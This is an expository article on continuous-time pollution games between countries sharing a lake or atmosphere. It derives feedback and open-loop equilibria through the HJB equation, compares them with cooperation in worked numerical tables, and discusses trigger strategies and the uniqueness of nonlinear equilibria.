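# Pollution games in continuous time: shared stocks, feedback equilibria and uncertain ecology

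## What the game contains and what counts as a solution

A pollution game is a mathematical model of several countries or firms, called *players*, that emit into the same lake, sea or atmosphere. Each player gains from the production that causes its emissions, all of them suffer from the pollution that builds up, and no authority sets the total. Time is continuous and a differential equation describes how the pollution changes, so theorists call the model a *differential game*. De Zeeuw (2024), in *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications*, describes the method as a combination of optimal control theory, which finds the best path for a single decision-maker, and game theory, which covers several decision-makers whose choices affect one another.

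In one example, two countries share a lake. Farmers in both spread fertiliser, and rain washes phosphorus from the fields into the lake, where it feeds algae that spoil the water for everyone. Kossioris, Plexoysakis and colleagues (2006) point out in *Feedback Nash Equilibria for Non-Linear Differential Games in Pollution Control* that carbon dioxide in a shared atmosphere has the same structure.

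### The stock and the payoffs

Noise is a *flow pollutant* because it does harm only while it is being emitted. Phosphorus in a lake is a *stock pollutant* because the harm depends on how much has accumulated, so phosphorus from a farm that closed ten years ago may still be feeding algae. The distinction depends partly on how quickly a pollutant clears compared with how often policy is set. Rain clears soot from the air within days, so a government that sets policy by the year can treat soot as a flow pollutant.

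For a stock pollutant the model needs an equation that carries the past forward:

dP/dt = ΣE − kP

P is the stock, in tonnes of phosphorus in the lake or of excess carbon in the air. E is one player's emissions in tonnes per year, and ΣE is the total for all n players. The decay rate k is the share of the stock lost each year through outflow, burial in sediment or chemical breakdown. At k = 0.08, about half of any given tonne is gone after nine years. The left-hand side, dP/dt, is the rate at which the stock changes, in tonnes per year. When total emissions equal decay, the stock stays constant and the lake is in a *steady state*.

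Holding the decay rate k constant is a simplification. *Pollution Control* (Long, 1992) does so to keep the model tractable and refers readers to earlier work on decay rates that vary.

Each player then wants the largest possible value of

∫ e^(−rt) [AE − E²/2 − sP²/2] dt,

where the integral runs from today into the indefinite future. Dockner and Long (1991), in *International Pollution Control*, wrote the two-country game in this form and with these letters. The bracket is one year's net benefit in money. A is the value of the first tonne emitted, and the term E²/2 makes each further tonne worth a little less, so that the marginal tonne is worth A − E. (The coefficient of one on E²/2 just fixes the unit of money.) Damage sP²/2 grows faster than the stock: one more tonne costs a player sP per year, which is small in a clean lake and large in a dirty one. Where damage rises in simple proportion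 to the stock, cP takes the place of the last term. The discount rate r shrinks later payoffs, and at r = 0.04 a benefit 17 years away counts for half.

For example, suppose that A = 1, s = 0.01 and neither country cares about the lake. Each emits until an extra tonne would bring it no benefit, which happens at E = 1, and the stock rises towards 2/0.08 = 25. At that level, each country earns 0.5 a year from its emissions and loses 3.1 a year to the damage.

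Dockner and Long acknowledge that they use quadratic terms for convenience, because equilibria can be derived analytically only for special classes of game. The two countries in the game are also identical, whereas real countries differ. Long mentions that some might even gain from global warming.

### Cooperation as a yardstick

The *cooperative benchmark* is the set of emissions that maximises the sum of all players' payoffs. Finding it requires knowing how much harm a tonne of pollution does to each country. A tonne that enters the lake today does harm for as long as any of it remains. After t years a share e^(−kt) is left, and discounting shrinks the harm by a further factor of e^(−rt). The *shadow price* of the stock is the total discounted future harm to a player from one more unit today. In a lake whose stock stays at P, it is sP/(r + k) for each country. Long derives the general form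 for a steady state, which is marginal damage divided by r + k.

At a constant stock of 4, the shadow price is 0.04/0.12, or 0.33, for one country and 0.67 for the two together. Cooperating countries emit until the benefit of the marginal tonne equals the harm it does to both of them. De Zeeuw notes that a tax equal to the shadow price would lead producers to the same result, provided the tax covers the harm to both countries.

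If the two countries agreed to cooperate, either could gain by emitting a little more while the other kept to the deal. Under the agreement, each cuts emissions until the benefit it would get from another tonne equals the damage that tonne would do to both countries, which is twice the damage to the emitter alone. Cooperation is the best joint outcome, but as Dockner and Long put it, it is not an equilibrium, so it needs a binding agreement or a credible threat to sustain it. Long thinks coordination costs make full cooperation unlikely in practice and uses it as a benchmark for everything else.

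### Calendars and rules

In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's choice is the best reply to the others' choices. The definition doesn't specify what kind of thing a player chooses, and in a game over time this affects the outcome.

A country can fix its emissions for every future date at the start, taking the other country's plan as given. This is an *open-loop plan*, and two such plans that are best replies to each other form an open-loop equilibrium. Alternatively, a country can follow an *emission rule*, which gives its emissions for each level of the stock. For example, a rule might set emissions at 0.6 units a year when the stock is 3 and 0.5 when it is 6. A set of rules is a *feedback equilibrium* if each rule is the best reply to the others from every stock level. Economists also call this equilibrium Markov-perfect, because the rules depend on the past only through the current stock.

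A single planner who faces no surprises gets the same result from a calendar of emissions fixed in advance as from a rule that sets emissions according to the current stock of pollution. With two countries the results differ, even without surprises, because each country's best choice depends on how its neighbour would respond to extra emissions. A neighbour following a calendar would not respond, whereas one following a rule would see a dirtier lake and adjust. In the simplest feedback equilibrium it would cut its own emissions, which tempts each country to emit more in the first place.

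If a flood washes phosphorus off the fields and raises the stock overnight from 3 to 6, countries with rules based on the current stock apply them to the new figure. Neither has a reason to change its rule, because the rules were already best replies to each other at a stock of 6. Countries with calendars are left with plans they worked out for a much cleaner lake. Each would like to revise its plan and knows that the other would too, so the calendars stay in force only if the countries are committed to them.

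Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2026), in *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources*, use the standard labels for this difference. The open-loop equilibrium is *weakly* time-consistent because neither government wants to change course as long as the stock follows the predicted path. The feedback equilibrium is *strongly* time-consistent because it holds from any stock at any date. Following its rule is always in each government's own interest, given the other's rule, so neither has to promise to do so.

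Commitment can leave players better off, though. De Zeeuw retells an example from Starr and Ho (1969) in which two players each choose 0 or 1 in each of two stages and want low costs. Their first choices determine which of three situations they face in the second stage. If they commit to both choices in advance, they end with costs of 3 and 2. Player 1 could gain from a different first move only if player 2 then reacted to the new situation, which player 2's commitment prevents. Without commitment, player 2 would react, because keeping its planned choice would cost it 4 and switching would cost it 3. Player 1 therefore makes the different move, player 2 anticipates this and changes its own first move, and both end with costs of 4.

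In de Zeeuw's working of the example, the higher costs come from the loss of commitment, not from the extra information. The players still reach the lower-cost outcome when they can observe the situation, as long as they stay committed to their second choice whatever they see.

The feedback equilibrium is usually the better assumption for governments, because they rarely bind their successors to fifty years of emission figures and can measure the stock, such as the phosphorus in a lake. Long, whose own model uses open-loop plans, recommends the Markov-perfect concept where credible commitment is impossible. De Zeeuw defends open-loop plans where observing the stock and revising the strategy is expensive. *Optimal policies for environmental assets under spatial heterogeneity and global awareness* (2025) proves that, in one environmental game, the two equilibria converge as the number of players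 grows. Intuitively, a player too small to affect the stock provokes no reaction from the others. This limit is a poor approximation for two countries sharing a lake.

### One short interval of time

In a feedback equilibrium, each player's rule must be the best reply to the other players' rules at every stock level and for the whole future. Dynamic programming makes such rules easier to find by reducing the problem to a single short step of time.

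Let V(P) be the *value function*: the best discounted payoff that a country can obtain from stock P onwards, given its neighbour's rule φ(P). Consider the next short interval, of length Δ. The country picks E, collects the net benefit for that interval, and passes a slightly different stock to its own future self, who will again do the best possible. Hence

V(P) ≈ max over E of { (AE − E²/2 − sP²/2)Δ + e^(−rΔ) V(P + [E + φ(P) − kP]Δ) }.

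If the stock is 4, both countries emit 0.5 and the interval is a tenth of a year, the country receives a payoff of 0.0295 and the stock rises to 4.068. Emitting 0.6 instead would add 0.0045 to its payoff and leave another 0.01 units in the lake, so the increase is worthwhile only if the future harm the country counts from each unit of stock is less than 0.45. By the rough estimates worked out earlier, that harm is 0.33 if the country counts only its own losses and 0.67 if it counts both countries' losses, so it would emit the extra amount in the first case but not in the second.

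To get from here to continuous time, let the interval shrink. The discount factor e^(−rΔ) is then close to 1 − rΔ, and the value of the new stock is close to V(P) plus the slope V′(P) times the change in the stock. V(P) cancels from both sides, and dividing by Δ leaves the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation*:

rV(P) = max over E of { AE − E²/2 − sP²/2 + V′(P)[E + φ(P) − kP] }.

The equation can be read as the accounts of an asset. The left side is the interest on the value V, and the right side is what the asset pays out now plus the change in its value as the stock moves. V′(P) is negative because a dirtier lake is worth less, and −V′(P) is the shadow price. Here the shadow price also includes the effect of the neighbour's reaction, which the formula sP/(r + k) leaves out. The best E is the one at which the benefit from the marginal tonne equals the shadow price.

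The equation still has two unknowns, V and the neighbour's rule φ. When the countries are identical and behave alike, φ is also the rule that solves the maximisation, which leaves one equation in V. De Zeeuw observes that this equation has no boundary condition, so there may be more than one equilibrium. The derivation also requires V to be differentiable everywhere, which is not always true in the lake models that Cai and colleagues study.

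### Where the games came from

The idea behind pollution games is older than their mathematics. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagined a herdsman on an open pasture who keeps the whole gain from adding one more animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Hardin wrote that pollution is the same problem "in a reverse way", because people put something into the commons rather than taking something out. The argument has no equation for how the pasture recovers, and its herdsmen do not adjust their behavior to the pasture's condition.

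Differential games supply both the framework for the pollution game and its solution concepts. Isaacs began developing them in the early 1950s, largely for military problems in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and Starr and Ho extended them to games without that restriction in 1969. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in the Economics of Natural Resources*, resource economists took up dynamic games around 1975 to 1980, with open-loop equilibria prominent in the early work and feedback equilibria later. The pollution game took its present shape within about two years. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1992) derived the feedback equilibrium with linear rules. Long (1992) compared cooperation with open-loop plans and added a case in which one country commits first and the other follows. Dockner and Long (1993), the journal version of their working paper, also allowed nonlinear rules.

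### Where the ecology can be uncertain

In all of these games the countries know the stock equation exactly, but nobody knows a real lake's dynamics that well. This uncertainty can enter the game at four points, which require different mathematics.

| What is uncertain | Change to the model | Example | Why it matters for emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks to the stock | A random term joins ΣE − kP | A flood washes in phosphorus | Players can observe the stock but cannot forecast it, so a calendar soon goes out of date |
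| The decay rate | k has a fixed value that nobody knows | Loss rates vary considerably across lakes (Kossioris and colleagues) | The shadow price depends on r + k: for a given constant stock, halving k from 0.08 to 0.04 raises it by half |
| The model itself | The true equation has a term that the players left out | Sediment releases old phosphorus back into the water | Policy that ignores such feedbacks can steer the lake into an undesirable state (Kossioris and colleagues) |
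| A threshold | Above some unknown stock, damage jumps or decay drops | A sudden large loss of ecosystem services (Cai and colleagues) | One more tonne may cost almost nothing or a great deal, and players may learn which only after crossing |

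## Solving the base case and measuring the excess pollution

When the countries know the decay rate and no shocks occur, the pollution game has an exact solution, a linear emission rule. Dockner and Long derived it for two countries, and de Zeeuw gives a version for any number. The gap between the stock under this rule and the cooperative stock measures the pollution caused by the failure to cooperate.

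### From the HJB equation to a straight line

With n identical countries, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for each one is

rV(P) = max over E of { AE − E²/2 − sP²/2 + V′(P)[E + (n − 1)φ(P) − kP] },

where (n − 1)φ(P) is what the other countries emit together.

The best E, at which the marginal benefit A − E equals the shadow price −V′(P), is A + V′(P). Identical countries all make this choice, and putting it in for everyone's emissions gives

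rV = A²/2 + nAV′ + (n − ½)(V′)² − kPV′ − sP²/2.

This is an equation for an unknown function, and the way to solve it is to guess the function's shape. If V is quadratic in P, its slope V′ is a straight line, and then no term on either side contains a power of P higher than the square. So a quadratic can fit. Write it as

V(P) = v − gP − mP²/2.

The slope is V′(P) = −(g + mP), so the emission rule becomes E = b − mP, where b = A − g is what a country emits when the lake is perfectly clean and m is how much it cuts emissions for each extra unit of stock. Finding the function V now means finding three numbers.

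The equation has to hold at every stock level, so the P² terms on the two sides must match, and likewise the P terms and the constants:

- P² terms: (2n − 1)m² + (2k + r)m − s = 0
- P terms: g = nAm/[r + k + (2n − 1)m], so that b = A[r + k + (n − 1)m]/[r + k + (2n − 1)m]
- constants: rv = A²/2 − nAg + (n − ½)g²

The first line gives m, the second then gives b, and the third gives v. A does not appear in the first line, so the profitability of emissions does not affect how strongly a country responds to a dirtier lake. It only raises or lowers the country's emissions by the same amount at every pollution level.

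At the base values, with two countries, the first line is 3m² + 0.2m − 0.01 = 0. It has two roots, 0.0333 and −0.1. Taking m = 0.0333 gives b = 0.1533/0.22 = 0.697, and the rule is

E = 0.697 − 0.0333P.

When two countries follow this strategy, the pollution stock P changes at the rate 1.394 − 0.1467P. The stock settles at 9.50, and any gap from that level halves about every 4.7 years.

The root m = −0.1 gives a different rule, E = −0.111 + 0.1P, under which countries emit more as the lake gets dirtier. Any stock above 1.85 would then grow without limit, so Dockner and Long discard the root as unstable. Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, show that capping emissions at A and cutting them off at zero does not make the rule an equilibrium. Countries would still emit nothing into an almost clean lake, where a tonne is worth nearly A and does almost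 no harm.

The surviving rule also needs a cut-off, because its formula gives negative emissions when the stock is above 20.9. Jaakkola and Wagener set emissions to zero above that level. If two countries had ignored the damage until the stock reached 25 and then adopted the rule, they would emit nothing for a little over two years and resume as the stock fell below 20.9. In Jaakkola and Wagener's version of the game, the rule with the cut-off is the only continuous one that forms a symmetric equilibrium. Rules with jumps can form others, most of which are better for the players.

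Two checks catch most algebra mistakes. First, V must equal the yearly payoff divided by r in a steady state, because nothing changes there. V(9.50) is −3.59, which matches the yearly payoff of −0.144 divided by 0.04, apart from rounding. Second, A − E must equal the shadow price g + mP. At a stock of 4, the shadow price is 0.303 + 0.133 = 0.436 and each country emits 0.564. The rough estimate of 0.33 for a lake held at 4 was too low for this equilibrium because the lake fills towards 9.50 and later damage is worse.

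### The cooperative and open-loop steady states

For open-loop plans de Zeeuw uses the *maximum principle*, the standard method for choosing a whole path at once. It attaches a shadow price p to the stock at every date and gives two conditions:

E = A − p and dp/dt = (r + k)p − sP.

In a steady state, a single country's shadow price p is constant, so p = sP/(r + k). Cooperating countries satisfy the same conditions, except that they count the damage to all n countries, so their shadow price is nsP/(r + k).

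The feedback equilibrium fits the same pattern. Differentiating its HJB equation with respect to P gives

dp/dt = [r + k + (n − 1)m]p − sP,

and hence a steady-state shadow price of sP/[r + k + (n − 1)m].

In every case, then, the steady-state shadow price is some constant c times the stock. Each country emits A − cP, total emissions have to equal decay kP, and the steady-state stock is

P = nA/(k + nc).

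The cases differ only in c. For two countries at the base values, c is 0.167 under cooperation, 0.083 under open-loop plans, 0.065 under feedback rules and zero if the players ignore the damage.

| How the countries decide | Steady-state stock | Emissions per country | Shadow price each acts on | Payoff per country per year | Discounted payoff per country from a clean lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
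| Cooperative benchmark | 4.84 | 0.194 | 0.806 | 0.058 | 3.03 |
| Open-loop plans | 8.11 | 0.324 | 0.676 | −0.057 | 1.94 |
| Linear feedback rules | 9.50 | 0.380 | 0.620 | −0.144 | 0.79 |
| Ignoring the damage | 25.0 | 1.000 | 0 | −2.625 | −29.2 |

(The first five columns describe the steady state. The last adds up the whole path from P = 0.)

The order of the rows holds generally. Long proved that open-loop plans pollute more than cooperation, and de Zeeuw proved that the linear feedback stock is higher still whenever there is more than one country. This follows from the formula for P because the extra term (n − 1)m is positive, which lowers c and raises the stock. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1992), in *International aspects of pollution control*, place the non-cooperative outcomes between the planner's and that of a market that ignores pollution. They also find that governments that cannot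 commit set lower emission charges. In the example, the charge, which equals the shadow price, is 0.676 with commitment and 0.620 without it.

In the feedback steady state, each country's yearly payoff is negative, which means that damage exceeds the benefit from emitting. Both countries would then be better off if neither had ever emitted, since their payoff would be zero. They reach this state because emitting benefits them at first, with each country's yearly payoff staying positive for about 13 years when the lake starts clean.

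### Two reasons for the excess

The feedback stock is nearly double the cooperative stock, exceeding it by 4.67 units. Dockner and Long attribute the inefficiency to two externalities, one from the shared stock and one from strategic behavior.

Like Hardin's herdsmen, each country ignores the harm it does to the others, which creates the stock externality. This externality is the only inefficiency in the open-loop equilibrium, where it raises the pollution stock from 4.84 to 8.11.

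*Dynamic Game of International Pollution Control with General Oligopolistic Equilibrium* shows how much this depends on who gets the benefit. It extends the Dockner–Long model to two countries with many polluting industries, each containing a few large firms. Without trade, it finds the usual ranking of cooperation, open-loop plans and linear feedback rules. With free trade and no trade costs, the three can lead to the same solution. Each country's welfare then depends on the emissions of both, so the countries share the gains from production as well as the pollution. Most of the paper's results assume identical countries, but it also shows that open-loop plans lead to more pollution than cooperation when the countries differ.

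The strategic externality comes from the neighbour's emission rule, E = 0.697 − 0.0333P. Suppose country 1 keeps one tonne of phosphorus out of the lake. Country 2 responds to the cleaner lake by emitting, at first, 0.0333 tonnes a year more than it otherwise would. This extra amount shrinks as the difference in the stock fades, but over the years it adds up to about 29% of the tonne. Country 1 gave up production to keep the tonne out, and country 2 produces more as a result.

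The reverse happens when country 1 emits an extra tonne. Nature removes 8% of the addition each year, and country 2's cuts offset a further 3.3%, so for country 1 the tonne fades at 11.3% a year. Country 1 gives up no production for the 3.3%, because country 2 makes those cuts. Country 1's own later adjustments can be left out of this calculation because its emissions are already at their best level, so a small change in them does not affect its payoff. At any given steady stock, country 2's reaction lowers the shadow price that country 1 acts on by 22%. Both countries reason this way, so the stock rises from 8.11 to 9.50.

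Jaakkola and Wagener write this as an effective discount factor. Harm t years after an emission normally gets the weight e^(−(r+k)t). When the other players respond to the stock, the exponent also includes (n − 1)t times the slope of their rule. With a slope of −m, the weight falls to e^(−(r+k+(n−1)m)t). In the example, the weight a country gives to future harm declines at 15.3% a year instead of 12%.

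*Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* proves, for one class of games, that the path of a linear feedback equilibrium is also an open-loop path of a game with a different discount rate. In the lake game, that rate is r + (n − 1)m, or 7.3%. Two countries that discount at 4% and take account of each other's response to the lake therefore pollute exactly as if they had committed to fixed emission schedules and discounted at 7.3%. Anyone who infers a government's patience from its emissions could therefore mistake the first case for the second.

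The strategic externality arises only under feedback rules, because a country following an open-loop plan does not react to changes in the stock. A graph of emissions against stock can be confusing here, because emissions also fall as the stock rises when both countries follow their open-loop plans from a clean lake. They fall by 0.037 tonnes a year per unit of stock, slightly more steeply than the 0.033 under the feedback rule. But each plan sets emissions by date, so if country 1 departed from its plan and the stock came out higher than expected, country 2 would still emit what it had scheduled.

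The externality does not arise under cooperation either, even though the cooperative rule is the steepest of the three and cuts emissions by 0.062 per unit of stock. A planner who raises emissions in one country and lowers them in the other counts the second country's lost production as a cost.

Economists found the same mechanism in other shared stocks at about the same time. *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods* (1991) shows that free-riding gets worse when people contribute over time and can base their contributions on the total so far, because they can then free-ride on future contributions as well as present ones. Rubio and Casino measure how much strategic behaviour adds to the overexploitation of a shared aquifer by comparing pumping in the two equilibria. Open-loop pumping includes only the externality that works through pumping costs, while feedback pumping also includes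 the strategic externality.

### How large each part is

By the same subtraction, the stock externality adds 3.27 units to the lake's stock and the strategic externality adds 1.40. If the lake starts clean, moving from cooperation to open-loop plans lowers each country's discounted payoff by 1.09, and moving from open-loop plans to feedback rules lowers it by another 1.15. The strategic externality therefore causes 30% of the excess stock but about half of the payoff loss.

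This happens because the loss from departing from the best joint outcome grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a small departure does little damage. The strategic externality pushes the countries further from an optimum they have already left. The order of subtraction also matters, because there would be no strategic externality to measure if the countries already accounted for all the harm they do to each other.

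Steady-state payoffs are easy to calculate but a poor substitute for the discounted figures, because even cooperating countries do not aim to maximise them. The best constant stock for a country that ignored the timing of payoffs would be 3.45, with a yearly payoff of 0.069. Cooperating countries that discount at 4% accept a stock of 4.84 and a yearly payoff of 0.058, because they can emit more on the way there.

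How bad non-cooperation looks also depends on the comparison. If the baseline is countries that ignore the damage, linear feedback rules achieve 93% of the possible gain from a clean lake. This figure is high largely because ignoring the damage is ruinous in this example, so even selfish restraint avoids most of the loss. Jaakkola and Wagener make the same comparison for climate change, with five equal major powers, a discount rate of 1.5% and carbon that decays at only 0.1% a year. In their model, the linear equilibrium achieves a bit more than half of the possible gain.

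The excess also depends on the ecology. If k is 0.04 instead of 0.08, the cooperative stock falls from 4.84 to 3.70. Each tonne stays in the lake longer and does more harm, so cooperating countries cut their emissions by more than enough to offset the slower decay. The feedback stock rises slightly, from 9.50 to 9.75. Countries without an agreement also cut, but not by enough, partly because each now responds more strongly to the stock (m rises from 0.033 to 0.041) and so gives the other more reason to emit. The feedback stock is 2.6 times the cooperative one instead of twice.

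### Adding players and dividing them

When ten countries share the lake, each with the same benefits and damage as before, the stock reaches 23.2 under linear feedback rules, compared with 1.19 under cooperation. This comparison does not isolate the effect of having more decision-makers.

Going from two countries to ten also multiplies both the capacity to emit and the number of victims by five. If all ten countries ignored the damage, the stock would reach 125 instead of 25. A planner counts ten times one country's harm from each tonne instead of twice, so the cooperative stock falls. Under cooperation, each country emits almost nothing, less than 0.01 a year.

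We can change only the number of decision-makers by dividing the same farmland and shoreline among ten governments. Each government then has a fifth of a former country. Its benefit is AE − 5E²/2, its damage is sP²/10, and the most it would want to emit is 0.2. The cooperative stock stays at 4.84 because nothing physical has changed. Some versions of the game do much the same by adding average emissions, multiplied by a constant, to the stock.

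| Players | Cooperative | Open-loop | Linear feedback | Ignoring the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 countries | 4.84 | 8.11 | 9.50 | 25 |
| 5 full-sized countries | 2.31 | 10.1 | 16.1 | 62.5 |
| 10 full-sized countries | 1.19 | 10.9 | 23.2 | 125 |
| The original two, divided into 5 | 4.84 | 13.6 | 14.8 | 25 |
| The original two, divided into 10 | 4.84 | 17.6 | 18.3 | 25 |

Dividing control still makes the outcome much worse, raising the feedback stock from 9.50 to 18.3. Nearly all of the increase comes from the stock externality, since each government bears a tenth of the total harm and ignores the rest. The strategic externality adds only 0.6 to the stock, because the other governments barely respond to one that small.

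The effect reverses when the ten countries are full-sized. Each responds less to the stock than a country in the two-country game does (m is 0.018), but the other nine together cut emissions by 0.164 for every extra unit of stock, about five times the response in the two-country game. Each country acts as if it discounted at 20% a year, and the strategic externality accounts for more than half of the excess. As more full-sized countries are added, the open-loop stock approaches 12, while the feedback stock rises without limit.

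*Optimal policies for environmental assets under spatial heterogeneity and global awareness* proves that open-loop and feedback equilibria converge as the number of players grows. In the lake game, they converge when many small governments replace two large ones, but not when each new emitter is as large as the existing ones, because each can still change the stock noticeably. A modeller who wants to replace feedback rules with the easier open-loop calculation therefore has to consider the size of each player as well as the number of players.

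The direction of the group-size effect depends on which equilibrium the players are in. *The Free Rider Problem* studies a durable public good that players can add to or withdraw from, and finds a range of steady states. As the number of players grows, the highest steady state rises and the lowest falls. The linear pollution rule follows only one equilibrium as n changes, so its result is not a general law about group size.

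### Why the cooperative rule does not enforce itself

With two countries, the cooperative rule is E = 0.493 − 0.0618P. If both follow it, pollution in the lake settles at 4.84 and each country earns 0.058 a year. Suppose country 2 follows the rule whatever happens, and country 1 looks for its best reply.

At a stock of 4.84, emitting one more tonne is worth 0.806 to country 1. If country 2's emissions did not change, the tonne would do country 1 harm worth 0.403, half the total harm. The harm to country 1 is smaller still under country 2's rule, because country 2 cuts its emissions sharply when the stock rises. Country 1's best reply, found by the same method of guessing a quadratic and matching coefficients, is E = 0.798 − 0.0284P. Under this rule, country 1 immediately more than triples its emissions, from 0.194 to 0.661.

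The stock then climbs to 7.58. By then country 1 is emitting 0.583 and earning 0.125 a year, more than twice its cooperative payoff, while country 2 has cut its emissions to 0.024 and is losing 0.264 a year. Country 1's discounted payoff from the moment it breaks the agreement is 4.17, compared with 1.44 if it had kept to it. The cooperative rule is not an equilibrium because it responds to pollution regardless of who caused it, so a country that follows the rule cuts its own emissions when the other pollutes more.

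The linear feedback rule survives the same test, at the price of a dirtier lake.

A threat could hold the agreement together. Dockner and Long describe *trigger strategies*, in which each country keeps to the cooperative rule as long as the other does and switches to non-cooperative behaviour after a breach. The linear feedback rule can serve as the punishment, since each country would want to carry it out once the other had switched. From a stock of 4.84 it gives each country a discounted payoff of −1.06, so a breach that brought it on at once would turn 1.44 into −1.06. With the best reply just described, country 1 would have to escape punishment for about 18 years before cheating paid. (A country that expected punishment would cheat differently and might need less time.)

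A country following a trigger strategy has to know who emitted what in the past to carry out its threat. The emission rules don't require this information, and a country can follow the linear one just by measuring the phosphorus in the lake.

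## Checking whether the equilibrium is the only one

The linear rule E = 0.697 − 0.0333P came from guessing that the value function is quadratic, which misses any solutions of a different shape. Basar (2026) lists three publications from 1971 that claimed that linear-quadratic games have only linear equilibria, and gives a two-stage counterexample with uncountably many equilibria. In that example, one player can base its second move on the starting state as well as the current one, which the emission rules used here do not allow. The pollution game has many equilibria even without such memory. Dockner and Long attribute this to the infinite horizon, which leaves the game without a boundary condition.

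### One equation for every smooth rule

Tsutsui and Mino found the missing solutions in 1990, in a game between two firms selling at a price that adjusts slowly. Their method is to solve for the strategy directly instead of guessing the value function, and Dockner and Long applied it to pollution. With two identical countries, the best emissions satisfy V′ = E − A. Putting this into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation gives

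rV = 3E²/2 − (A + kP)E + AkP − sP²/2.

Now differentiate both sides with respect to P, keeping in mind that E depends on P, and replace V′ with E − A once more:

E′(P) = [(r + k)(E − A) + sP] / (3E − A − kP).

The equation no longer contains the value function and gives the slope of the emission rule. (With n countries, 3E − A becomes (2n − 1)E − (n − 1)A.) Choosing an emission level at one stock and following the slope in both directions gives a candidate rule. The equation doesn't fix the starting level, so there are infinitely many candidates. Only two are straight lines: the linear equilibrium rule and the rising line E = −0.111 + 0.1P, which failed as an equilibrium in the base case. They cross at a stock of 6.06.

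In a steady state 2E = kP, and the equation simplifies to

E′ = r + k − sP/(A − E).

This is a rearrangement of the familiar condition that marginal benefit equals the shadow price. A country whose neighbour follows a rule with slope E′ discounts the harm from a tonne at r + k − E′, so its shadow price is sP/(r + k − E′), which must equal the marginal benefit, A − E. For instance, to hold the lake at 7, each country must emit 0.28, and the slope must be 0.023. Under such a rule, a country emits slightly more when the lake gets dirtier. Its neighbour can no longer count on it to offset extra pollution, so both emit less.

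The lake also has to return to the steady state after a small disturbance. Since dP/dt = 2E(P) − kP, this requires E′ < k/2: total emissions must rise more slowly with the stock than decay does. Combining the two conditions gives

P > 2A(2r + k) / [k(2r + k) + 4s],

which is 6.06 at the base values. (It matches the crossing point of the two lines only because k happens to be twice r.) Smooth nonlinear rules can therefore hold the lake well below the linear rule's 9.50, but not at the cooperative 4.84.

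The cooperative stock is 2A(r + k)/[k(r + k) + 4s], so the bound is the stock that cooperating countries would choose if they discounted at 2r instead of r. At a discount rate of 1%, the bound is 4.17 and the cooperative stock is 3.81, and both approach 3.45 as r goes to zero. This is Dockner and Long's best-known result, that sufficiently patient governments could settle near the cooperative stock without a treaty or a record of each country's emissions.

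They did not conclude that governments can leave pollution alone. Both countries would have to pick the same rule from an infinite set, and the model assumes identical countries with complete information. They also acknowledged that the nonlinear rules do not cover every level of the pollution stock, and later work focused on this problem.

### Where the smooth rules break down

Under the rule that holds the lake at 7, emissions also equal decay at a stock of 5.09, but this steady state is unstable. Below it the countries emit less than the lake removes, and at 2.25 emissions reach zero. If both countries kept to the rule, a lake that started at 4 would become completely clean while the farmers in both countries stood idle. That cannot be an equilibrium, for the same reason that the rising straight line could not.

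Dockner and Long define the rule only for stocks from which the lake reaches its stable steady state, here those above 5.09. But a country that stopped emitting for a while could let the stock fall below 5.09, where its payoff is undefined, so nobody can check whether the deviation would benefit it. Rowat (2007), in *Non-linear strategies in a linear quadratic differential game*, objects that this removes the comparison needed to establish a Nash equilibrium.

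Rowat therefore requires a rule to cover every possible stock and considers only continuous rules. He discards curves that double back, since they would assign two emission levels to one stock, and curves along which emissions grow without limit. He also discards rules that keep emissions at zero in an almost clean lake. The linear rule, cut off at zero, always survives. A continuum of nonlinear rules survives with it under a condition that de Frutos and Martín-Herrán (2017), in *Selection of a Markov perfect Nash equilibrium*, state for the Dockner–Long game:

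k² + 3kr + 2r² < s.

The left side factors into (k + r)(k + 2r), and the condition holds exactly when the rising straight line starts above zero emissions in a clean lake. At the base values the left side is 0.0192 and s is 0.01, so the condition fails, which rules out every smooth rule that would have led to a stock between 6.06 and 9.50. The condition would hold if the discount rate were below about 1.3%, or if the decay rate were below 0.042. So the decay rate, an ecological parameter that nobody knows precisely, can determine whether the game has one continuous equilibrium or infinitely many.

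Even where the condition holds, the gain in water quality may be tiny. With k = 0.04, the surviving nonlinear rules lead to steady stocks between 9.71 and 9.75, and the linear rule leads to 9.75. The payoffs differ more, because under the nonlinear rules the countries emit almost nothing while the lake is clean, so pollution builds up much more slowly. Starting from a clean lake, each country's discounted payoff is between −0.17 and zero under these rules and −1.59 under the linear rule.

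Rowat also finds that the nonlinear equilibria disappear as the lower limits on emissions and the stock are removed. A modeller who drops the constraint E ≥ 0 for convenience may therefore change the number of equilibria.

The shape of the benefit function also matters. Cai and colleagues report a result by Wirl (2007) that nonlinear rules relieve the tragedy of the commons only if the elasticity of marginal utility increases with emissions. This elasticity is the percentage fall in the value of a marginal tonne when emissions rise by 1%. With the standard quadratic benefit AE − E²/2, it is E/(A − E), which rises from zero to infinity as emissions go from zero to A. Someone who chooses this function for its easy algebra therefore also assumes, perhaps without noticing, the property on which the optimistic result depends.

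The elasticity of a power function is constant. Jaakkola and Wagener (2020) study this case in *All symmetric equilibria in differential games with public goods*. They find a single continuous equilibrium when the elasticity is above one, but note that several can exist when it is low enough (below one half for two countries).

### Letting emissions jump

Rowat's conclusion depends on ruling out jumps, but jumps arise naturally in these games. Even when a neighbour's rule is smooth, there may be a stock at which cleaning up and letting the lake fill are equally good for a country. Its best emissions are then low on one side of that stock and high on the other. If the model allows only continuous rules, such a country has no best reply.

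Jumps also create a technical problem. Suppose both countries emit 0.6 whenever the stock is below 6 and nothing when it is above. The stock rises by 0.72 a year just below 6 and falls by 0.48 a year just above it, so it should stay at 6. But neither emission level keeps it there, so the differential equation has no solution in the ordinary sense. Earlier authors excluded pairs of rules that cause this problem. Bernhard objected in 2024 that the rules open to one country would then depend on what the other had chosen, which a non-cooperative game does not allow.

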